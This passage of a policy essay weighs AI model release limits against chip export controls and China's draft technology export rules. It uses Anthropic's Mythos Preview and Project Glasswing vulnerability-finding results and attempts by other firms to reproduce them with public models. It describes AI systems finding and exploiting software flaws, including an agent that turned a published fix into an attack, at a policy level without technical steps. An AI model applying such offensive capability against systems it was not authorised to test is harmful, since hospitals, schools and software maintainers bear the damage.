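Now suppose B is 12 months and a release limit lengthens it to 16. The effect of the extra four months depends on A.

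| Months the defences take (A) | Exposure with a 12-month buffer | Exposure with a 16-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | None |
| 14 | 2 months | None |
| 18 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 60 | 48 months | 44 months |

If the hospitals need 10 months to finish the work, the limit achieves nothing, because they would have finished before the model spread even without the limit. If they need 14 months, the limit removes all of the exposure. If they need 18, it removes two thirds, and if they need 60, only a twelfth.

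If criminals would attack a few hospitals every month, cutting the exposure from 48 months to 44 prevents four months of attacks, as many as a four-month cut to a shorter exposure would. But if the danger is a single disaster caused by a patient attacker who needs one opportunity, he will probably find it in 44 months just as he would in 48. The value of a short delay therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as on how quickly people can make repairs.

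The calculation also assumes that the hospitals start work on the day of the warning. If they wait six months for a budget, they finish six months later and are exposed for six months longer, unless they had time to spare. The calculation also assumes that all the hospitals finish at once, but in practice some would be safe long before others.

If a limit delays every new capability by four months, attackers stay four months behind where they would otherwise be for as long as the limit holds. The delay does not grow each year, because the limit delays each capability separately. Suppose closed models reach new capabilities in months 0, 12 and 24, and open-weight models match each one eight months later, in months 8, 20 and 32. With the limit, open-weight models match them in months 12, 24 and 36, so the third capability arrives four months late rather than twelve.

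Defenders likewise get four extra months for each capability, and they cannot save them up. Some of their work helps with every later model, as when a hospital learns to install fixes within a day. Other work must be redone each time, and if it takes longer than the 12 months between capabilities, unfinished work accumulates. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances, even with a well-used buffer, if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. A buffer can also end without notice if someone discovers a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

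### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create and use a buffer of this kind when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that help secure open-source software. It did not plan to release the preview generally, and said it needed better safeguards before offering models of that class to the public. About 150 more organisations in over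 15 countries joined later, in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of a later company post.

Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

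Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of it, and somebody has to check each report, design a repair and publish it. Anthropic ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws and 1,094 as serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic acknowledged that the main difficulty was now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them, but it expected many more repairs soon because the customary 90 days for fixing a reported flaw had not run out.

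Few of those repairs appear in the company's public records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives early November figures from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who has tracked the repairs since the launch. Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. After Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Maintainers had received 4,866 of these without yet recording a repair, and only 217 were listed as fixed. That is about 0.6 per cent of all the findings or, more fairly, about 4 per cent of the roughly 5,100 that maintainers knew about. The number fixed had risen by only 15 since September.

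The ledger leaves out some repairs. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found in September that Anthropic claimed 421 repaired flaws on its own dashboard while the ledger showed 202. The ledger also omits some of the flaws that partners fixed in their own products, since Mozilla alone repaired more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger records for the whole project. The security writer Bruce Schneier took the low numbers as a reason for distrust, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that he did not understand the data and that the company's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has a reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of its claims.

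Some findings were not worth the maintainers' time. Garrity reported that, of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he had examined 34 by early November and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Curl is an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already searched it, but Stenberg still had to spend time on the false reports.

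Large software companies have used the time to repair their products. Microsoft, one of the partners, fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November and more than 5,100 over the year so far, against an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hackaday reported in October that Microsoft credits AI for the volume, but the figures do not show how much of this is due to Mythos rather than other models. Mythos's contribution is also uncertain across a wider group, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. The number of serious flaws recorded in May at 21 major organisations was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Epoch thinks that the partners may simply have spent much more on looking.

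A fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it, and there is much less evidence about this last step. In some months, administrators now have to test and install more than a thousand Microsoft fixes. A published fix can also help attackers by showing them the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released fix into a working attack without human help. Anyone who installs fixes late may therefore be in more danger after a flaw becomes public than before. Administrators can at least choose what to install first, since attackers are known to have used only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws recorded in 2026.

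Nobody has shown how many attacks the project prevented. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Perhaps the repairs came in time, or perhaps attackers had little use for these flaws anyway.

### What Aisle and Vidoc reproduced

The head start would have been worth less if attackers could already do the same things with public models. The R Street Institute says Aisle and Vidoc did so with open-weight models, but the companies' own accounts support a narrower conclusion. Both companies also sell security products, so they would benefit if customers thought Mythos was unnecessary.

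Aisle tested inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, on flaws that Anthropic had already described in public. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that his team isolated the relevant code, added some context and asked the models to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading result. Only one recovered the full reasoning behind a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not measure whether a model could search a large body of software by itself.

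After he published, a reader pointed out that one of the models also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Aisle then ran six models three times each on both the flawed and the repaired code. All six found the real flaw every time, but three also reported a flaw in the repaired code every time, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was right in every run. A model that reports a flaw whether or not there is one would be of little use to someone searching thousands of files.

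Aisle's next experiment came closer to an unaided search. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that has a cheap model examine every file in turn and then review the possible flaws it has flagged. For the FreeBSD flaw, the team still chose the file but gave the model all of it. gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and did not report it in the repaired version.

The program then searched the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without being told where to look. It flagged hundreds of possible bugs, and after a closer review of the 30 to 40 most promising, the team reported several real, previously unknown bugs. One had apparently been there for 26 years. All of Aisle's experiments that weekend cost less than $100. However, the search used GPT-5.4-nano, one of OpenAI's closed models. Open-weight models later recognised the 26-year-old bug too, but only after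 Aisle gave them the right file.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent blogger clearbluejar tried the program with two open-weight models on about 50 files, a middle case between one file and a whole kernel. Both models seemed at first to miss the FreeBSD flaw, but a second run made that result less clear.

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Vidoc Security used two publicly available closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no open-weight models. Vidoc told each model which file to search, and the model then divided the file into sections and examined them one by one. Both models found the flaws in FreeBSD and in the encryption library Botan in all three attempts, but only Claude Opus 4.6 found the one in OpenBSD. Neither fully reproduced the two other cases. Vidoc did not try to build the complete attack that Anthropic had described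 for FreeBSD.

These results make the head start look smaller in one respect. Without waiting for Mythos, skilled attackers could already find serious flaws with public models, some of them very cheap, if they had a good way to tell real flaws from false alarms. But most of the tests gave the models a hint that nobody has when searching for an unknown flaw, and the only large unguided search used a closed model, whose developer can monitor how it is used.

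The restriction probably mattered more for turning flaws into working attacks than for finding them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure the ability to build such attacks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch saw no comparably clear jump in finding flaws, although Mythos raised fewer false alarms. Fort also concedes that the open models, though they reasoned well about the FreeBSD flaw, did not come up with the inventive step in Mythos's attack.

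If that is right, the limit hindered attackers more than defenders. An attacker has to both find flaws and exploit them, while a company repairing its own software can do much of the work just by finding them. Public models could help the company do that during the months when attackers lacked the best tool for exploiting the flaws.

### Unused time and excluded users

The open-source figures support the complaint that people will waste the time. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government's record on making society more resilient has been underwhelming, because the work requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. They also fear that a country which relies on restriction will neglect its defences and suffer more damage when the restriction fails. In the hospital example, if a limit added four months to the buffer but led administrators to start six months later, hospitals with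 no time to spare would be two months worse off.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting politicians to become more willing to pay for stronger infrastructure as AI becomes a more prominent issue and makes the economy grow. That is a guess about politics, and Glasswing only partly supports it. Companies that owned their software and employed people to repair it used the time well. Many open-source maintainers could not, and Anthropic's budget may not have helped. It provided up to $100 million for running the model and $4 million for groups that support the people who deal with the results. Spending more on checking and repair would have made better use of the delay. Earlier reports would also have helped, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them.

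Defenders outside the chosen group have to wait along with the attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and point to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that are poorly defended now. Fort objects to the principle, arguing that software becomes safer when its maintainers have the tools that find its flaws, and that hiding those tools does not help.

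Outsiders gain something from other people's access to Mythos. A school that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 repairs when it updates the browser, but those repairs don't help with a program that a local contractor wrote for it years ago. The school could check that program with a public model, and Anthropic says that many of these can already find large numbers of flaws. In three weeks, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Anthropic also widened access to Mythos over time. Each new member makes the arrangement fairer but adds another place from which someone could misuse the model, so no government or company can include every defender and keep every attacker out.

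Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so keeping it from the public also stopped people with no interest in hacking from using it for ordinary programming or research. Kapoor and Narayanan object that such limits deprive the broader public of useful tools to stop a small number of wrongdoers. If a limit applies to everyone for four months, the public loses four months of benefits, which may be larger than the harm avoided, particularly when the defences were going to be ready anyway.

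A narrower limit reduces that cost. The developer can release the model with filters that block dangerous requests, then remove some of them for people who show a need. On 6 October, for example, Anthropic expanded its verification programme for security professionals to three levels of access and included Claude Mythos 5.1, according to the project's page. Professionals who qualify can now apply for the abilities that the company reserved for about 50 organisations in April. Amateurs also find real security flaws, but they may have more trouble qualifying.

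## The reply that controls on chips and distillation preserve leverage

Compute controls and defences against distillation might slow foreign developers, because they restrict what a developer needs to build a model. The limit on Mythos Preview kept one American model from most users but did not slow a company in Beijing that was training its own. The controls may also preserve leverage, which is something one side in a negotiation wants and the other can grant or withhold. A ban on publishing American weights gives the United States little leverage, since a Chinese developer can publish its own model with or without the ban. Advanced chips give it more, because Chinese developers want them and cannot yet get enough elsewhere.

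### From chips to a published model

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large amount of text, which takes a great deal of computing power. In post-training, the developer refines how the model does particular tasks, such as writing software, and can use a stronger model's answers as examples, a method called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the American state broadcaster VOA (2026) that defences against distillation will probably affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented computing will, because the defences hamper post-training for intermediate releases. He expects the limits on rented computing to matter more for the big pretraining runs behind flagship models.

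A training run takes roughly C ÷ (N × s) seconds, where C is the number of operations it requires, N is the number of chips, and s is the number of operations each chip performs per second in practice. Nvidia's H100, which exporters have needed a licence to send to China since 2022, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed from 30,000 H100s, it could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2025 rule on model weights, in about three months. With 15,000, it would need more than six months.

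A developer that loses half its chips can wait longer, buy more chips that are weaker, or find a way to reach the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation is one such way, so a government that restricts chips has a reason to care about distillation too. Training takes up only part of the time between releases. If it takes three months of a six-month cycle, halving the chips lengthens the cycle to nine months, or longer if the shortage also slows the experiments that researchers run before a big training run.

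A chip shortage can put a foreign developer further behind each year, whereas a four-month release limit delays every capability by the same amount. Suppose a developer is eight months behind the leaders and a shortage halves its rate of progress. It would fall another six months behind each year, so the gap would be 14 months after one year and 20 months after two. The real gap would probably grow more slowly, because a follower can copy methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

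Delaying one foreign supplier delays public access only until another publishes a model with the same capability. Suppose that home developers keep a capability private, and that foreign suppliers A and B would publish models with it in months 10 and 12. If chip controls delay A by six months and don't affect B, the public gets the capability in month 12, two months later than it would have without the controls. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on the capable developer that needs American chips least. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors.

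### Running a model after the download

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July statement (Anthropic 2026) that open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". For a large model, that compute is considerable. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them requires 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs many such sets of chips.

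Hardware therefore limits how widely people can use a published model, and how many copies an attacker can run at once. A criminal who wants to attack hundreds of organisations in one night needs more chips than one who attacks a single hospital. But some dangerous work needs very little computing. Aisle searched the whole FreeBSD kernel with a small closed model, as part of a weekend of experiments that cost less than $100.

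The American controls also mainly target Chinese companies, not everyone who might use a Chinese model. A hosting company in Texas or Frankfurt can run K3 on its own Nvidia chips for customers, provided it isn't supplying the computing to or for a company based in China. A criminal could rent a few dozen chips from an ordinary cloud company under a false name.

### Amodei's case

Amodei wrote his statement after reports that American officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting such a ban to protect its business. He replied that the company had never advocated one, and that a ban would not prevent misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked for three other measures.

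Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. His argument relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power and data. Since China can make only a limited number of advanced chips, he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.

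He also wants the government to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones but not past them.

His remaining proposal is mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it behaves as its developers intend (alignment). Less capable models, such as those from universities and small companies, would be exempt. Amodei disagrees with the companies that signed the July letter defending open weights when they say that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine would take years. He would settle such questions by testing. The testing would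 have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to it for biological weapons because China would be safer too.

Amodei wants to restrict chips mainly because he worries that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. He calls it irrelevant to that danger whether anyone can download the models. The worst case might be a model that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. He mentions the effect on misuse by criminals and terrorists as an indirect benefit, since fewer chips would hamper the training of models that American law cannot reach. In Toner's terms, his chip policy targets the frontier, and it does much less to stop someone from using an ability that has become cheap to reproduce.

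Anthropic also has a commercial interest in what Amodei proposes. It sells access to closed models and competes with Chinese developers whose models cost less. Amodei says that protecting American companies from competition has never been his goal. That answers the accusation about a ban, but chip controls and action against distillation would also slow Anthropic's competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic itself, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one. His interest makes independent evidence about chips more valuable, but it doesn't make his claims about them false.

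### The rule of November 2026

Before November 2026, the controls on chips left a large gap because Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), issued in May, explained that exporters had needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said on a podcast, ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that he believed much of it was for ByteDance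 and other Chinese companies. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that want to get round limits on physical exports.

The rule that closed this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review, a supplier needs a licence to rent out more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of what chips can do. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), equates this with roughly 750 H100s, at about 16,000 units each.

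On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. They could hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3. So the rule leaves a Chinese company enough rented computing power to adapt a model or serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a flagship model.

A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by having someone else rent the chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the supplier also needs a licence if a customer will use the chips to train or supply models for a Chinese company. Foreign-made equipment is covered if it contains any of the relevant American components, however small their share. Computing for recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, is exempt.

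The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad (2026) notes in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* that the text leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to a single customer's computing or to that of all the relevant customers of a data centre. The firm adds that data centres count as one only if a network lets them share work as a unit. A company might therefore rent a little under the limit at each of ten unconnected sites. This would help it serve customers, because each site can handle requests on its own, but it would help much less with pretraining, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results.

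The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed this requirement because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with barred users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing for their own chips.

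Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. VOA reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the deadline in guidance on 1 December and said it would consider each request separately. AnJie Broad warns that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. Many existing arrangements can continue until that date, although Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) points out that earlier rules already restricted some of them.

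As Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the same document rescinded the 2025 control on model weights, while Washington tightened a control on the hardware used to make the models.

### Delays that have happened and delays that people expect

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai and Moonshot, which develop the GLM and Kimi models, were both having trouble. Its account of their schedules comes from unnamed sources.

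| | What the sources say has happened | What the sources forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Z.ai planned a November release and had not made it, partly because of defences against distillation | The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot's work in general | Defences against distillation have slowed it, by an unstated amount | The interval between major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |
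| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | No missed date | Release could slip to around the middle of 2027 |

The delay so far was small. November had not ended when Reuters published, and one source said that Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year. That would be a slip of about a month. A chip rule a week old cannot have caused much of it. The source only partly blamed the defences against distillation, and a model with about three trillion parameters could run late for many other reasons.

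The longer delays are all forecasts. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at six-month intervals K4 would appear around January 2027. The forecast of a 12-month interval would put it in the middle of 2027, about six months late. But that forecast assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, and some of its suppliers may get licences.

Some effects on hardware were already visible. Reuters cites a report in The Information that Moonshot had scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. It also cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries in the rule. These reports show companies changing their plans within days, but not yet that a lack of chips has delayed a model.

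The evidence on distillation is also incomplete. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation explained the performance of Kimi K3, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That denial does not settle whether Moonshot used distillation in its work after K3. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment on its November report.

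One of the unnamed sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If that is correct, the defences did hamper Moonshot, but mostly shifted its distillation to other companies' models. A developer needs only one good model that it can query freely to distil, so how well each American company's defences work depends on those of its competitors. The sources may also have had reasons to exaggerate, since people close to a Chinese developer might want to show that the new rule is harmful or to explain away a late product.

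Meanwhile, on 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. That comparison needs independent testing before anyone relies on it. If it holds, the public got much of what GLM-5.5 might have offered in the same month that GLM-5.5 was due, and a smaller model needs fewer chips to run. A developer can miss its flagship model's release date without delaying the capability people were waiting for.

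### Four years of controls

Opponents of chip controls can point out that for years the controls failed to stop Chinese developers from coming close to the frontier. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains some of the early mistakes. American officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too much on limiting the speed at which chips exchange data, which manufacturers could get round by understating the speed or letting buyers adjust it later. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese company SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold China at 14 or 16 nanometres, which are less advanced.

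Defenders can answer that the controls were never tight enough for a fair test. After the first round in October 2022, Nvidia went on selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips. According to a policy report on The Republic of Agora (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The agency restricted many more chips in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025, but Chinese companies could still rent large amounts of computing abroad until November 2026. The record is therefore decent evidence that controls with such gaps don't keep Chinese developers far behind, but it provides little evidence about how they would have done with no controls.

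Every control so far has had a gap, which weakens this defence. Each round closed a gap that companies had found in the previous one, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Moonshot is now looking for computing capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times. Above the threshold, a European operator with American chips would need the same licence as one in Malaysia. But American officials would have to rely on the operator's records or on European governments to identify its customers.

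Chinese chips would be a more lasting solution to the shortage of computing. Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, but someone who knows its operations told Reuters that the computing available in China could not make up the shortfall. Triolo thinks 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of the leading Western developers. Reliability matters a great deal because a run can last for months and hardware faults can interrupt it.

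Tighter controls may also give Chinese developers more reason to publish weights and let hosting companies abroad serve their users. This is an inference from their incentives, and the controls could have the opposite effect. A developer that has spent a year training one model may want to recover the cost by keeping the weights private and selling access, as Alibaba did with the best version of Qwen 3.6.

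### Using leverage without losing it

Amodei's policy is to deny chips to China, which could slow Chinese developers. But Washington can use chips to win concessions only if it is willing to supply some of them on terms it can enforce.

The United States has already attached conditions to licensed sales of some advanced chips to China, in rules published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the amount that went to customers in the United States, the recipient had to screen its own users, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment before it left the country. These conditions protect American buyers and guard against unauthorised use. A government could also set conditions on model releases, such as requiring a developer to test its models for help with biological weapons before publishing them, or to keep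 the weights private if they fail. China would accept only if it wanted the chips more than it disliked the condition. The two governments agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue, where they could discuss such an exchange.

Selling chips also gives away some of the leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that sales of the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, increase China's supply of high-end chips and so its ability to build better models. Once the chips are in a Chinese data centre, Washington can refuse to sell more, but it cannot easily take back the old ones. Rented computing suits a bargain better because the customer knows the owner can cut off access if a licence lapses. The November rule allows for this, since officials will decide each application separately and can attach conditions.

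An offer's value depends on what the other side could do without it. Suppose Moonshot can release a major model every six months with overseas computing and every 12 months without it, as its sources forecast. An offer to restore its access to that computing would save it six months on each model. If Chinese chips later let it release one every eight months, the same offer would save it only two months, and Moonshot would concede less to get it.

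Withholding chips tends to speed up China's shift to domestic hardware, because it gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and complaints from those new customers help Huawei improve. Chan expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make China's industry less vulnerable to outside restrictions over time. Even a threat to withhold chips has some of this effect, since a sensible company looks for a second supplier before it is cut off. Continuing to sell chips would not preserve the leverage for ever either, because the Chinese government wants a domestic industry in any case. *All In*, the research firm Rhodium Group's analysis of the October 2023 controls, described them as a bet that time and innovation would favour the United States even as China tried to replace American technology. If that bet looks doubtful, it is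 better to trade chips for a commitment soon, while China's alternatives are still poor.

The leverage also depends on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced ones, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan. If the United States acts alone, companies in those countries can sell China what American companies may not. A 2024 report on The Republic of Agora examines how toolmakers in third countries used the American controls to win business from Chinese customers. It recommends that the United States limit further unilateral controls on chipmaking equipment and offer allies incentives to join common ones. The United States has done some of this by exempting countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted similar controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

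The November rule relies more on pressure. The five countries that now need licences include Singapore and Brazil, which may resent being treated as smuggling routes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened trade penalties for any government that ignores smuggling. The rule also burdens friendly countries. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for advanced-chip designers in Israel that do not already have American approval, because the rule does not let them qualify in the same way as designers in Taiwan or closer partner countries.

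Chip controls can therefore restrict a developer in Beijing only while suppliers in several other countries cooperate. Each new American demand gives those countries' governments another reason to build up suppliers that do not need American permission.

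## The reply that restraint influences other governments and developers

Chip controls deny hardware to foreign developers. A release limit might instead work by example, if officials in Beijing or a company in Hangzhou hold back a dangerous model partly because the Americans held theirs back first. The claim is that a foreign supplier is more likely to withhold a capability if the home country restricts it. A Chinese restriction alone would not prove this, because Beijing might have acted for its own reasons.

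Even a modest influence would be worth having. In the earlier example of suppliers A and B, a home limit delayed access by four months if A published and by 12 if A kept its weights private. If there is a 10 per cent chance that A would keep its weights private anyway, the expected delay is 4.8 months. If restraint at home raises that chance to 30 per cent, it rises to 6.4 months. But if restraint leads A to see a gap in the market and become certain to publish, the expected delay falls to four months.

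### How influence might work

A government can copy a rule that another government has already written. Copying saves work and lets officials describe the rule as normal international practice. But they may copy it for a different purpose, such as protecting an industry.

Restraint can also spread evidence of danger. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it told everyone, including officials in Beijing, that the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic could have published the same findings and released the model anyway, but a company that turns away paying customers gives outsiders some reason to believe its warning. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, so that reason is not conclusive.

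Reciprocity is a bargain in which one government limits releases on condition that the other does too. It only works if the first government is willing to lift its limit. If the United States restricts its developers whatever China does, China gets any benefit without having to limit its own releases. Unconditional restraint may therefore set a good example but be a poor way to start a negotiation.

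Restraint may also put pressure on other companies through their reputations. If the leading developers test their models for hacking ability before release, a developer that doesn't will look careless to customers and investors. Webster thinks the Chinese state could also face recriminations, like those over Covid, if a Chinese model seemed responsible for a catastrophic cyberattack.

### China's draft export controls

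The main evidence that China might restrict its models is a proposal that the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology made on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six AI technologies that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

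A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that core technology includes the weights, the source code, the architecture and methods for faster training. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links the size threshold to models trained on sensitive Chinese data, but the law firm treats such data as a separate ground for control.

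The computing test would not have applied to any model in October. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates that ChinaTalk cites. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than two trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the size test by building a smaller model. The ranking test would be harder to avoid, because the ministries named no ranking body and a high place on a single measure might be enough to trigger it.

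The ministries would treat the same restricted-category model differently depending on how people abroad use it, according to the Commerce Ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online, through an API, a website or an app | No licence |
| As a small version on the user's own device | No licence |
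| Through weights that are already public | No licence |
| Through newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| In other installations abroad | Licence |

A programmer in Lagos could therefore keep sending requests to a restricted model in China. An American cloud company that wanted to run its own copy of unpublished weights would have to wait for the developer to get a licence. This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two closed models even through Anthropic's own service.

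How much the draft would slow open releases depends on how its automatic licences would work. The ministry says that developers could export almost as soon as they file. But Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for automatic technology licences. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days, which would delay each model by about two weeks. However, the same ministry severely disrupted the world's supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary licences slowly. Colville thinks officials currently care more about monitoring releases than obstructing them, though they could later use the system to delay or block one. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, likewise argues that Beijing is showing that it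 can shut off the supply of open models without doing so now.

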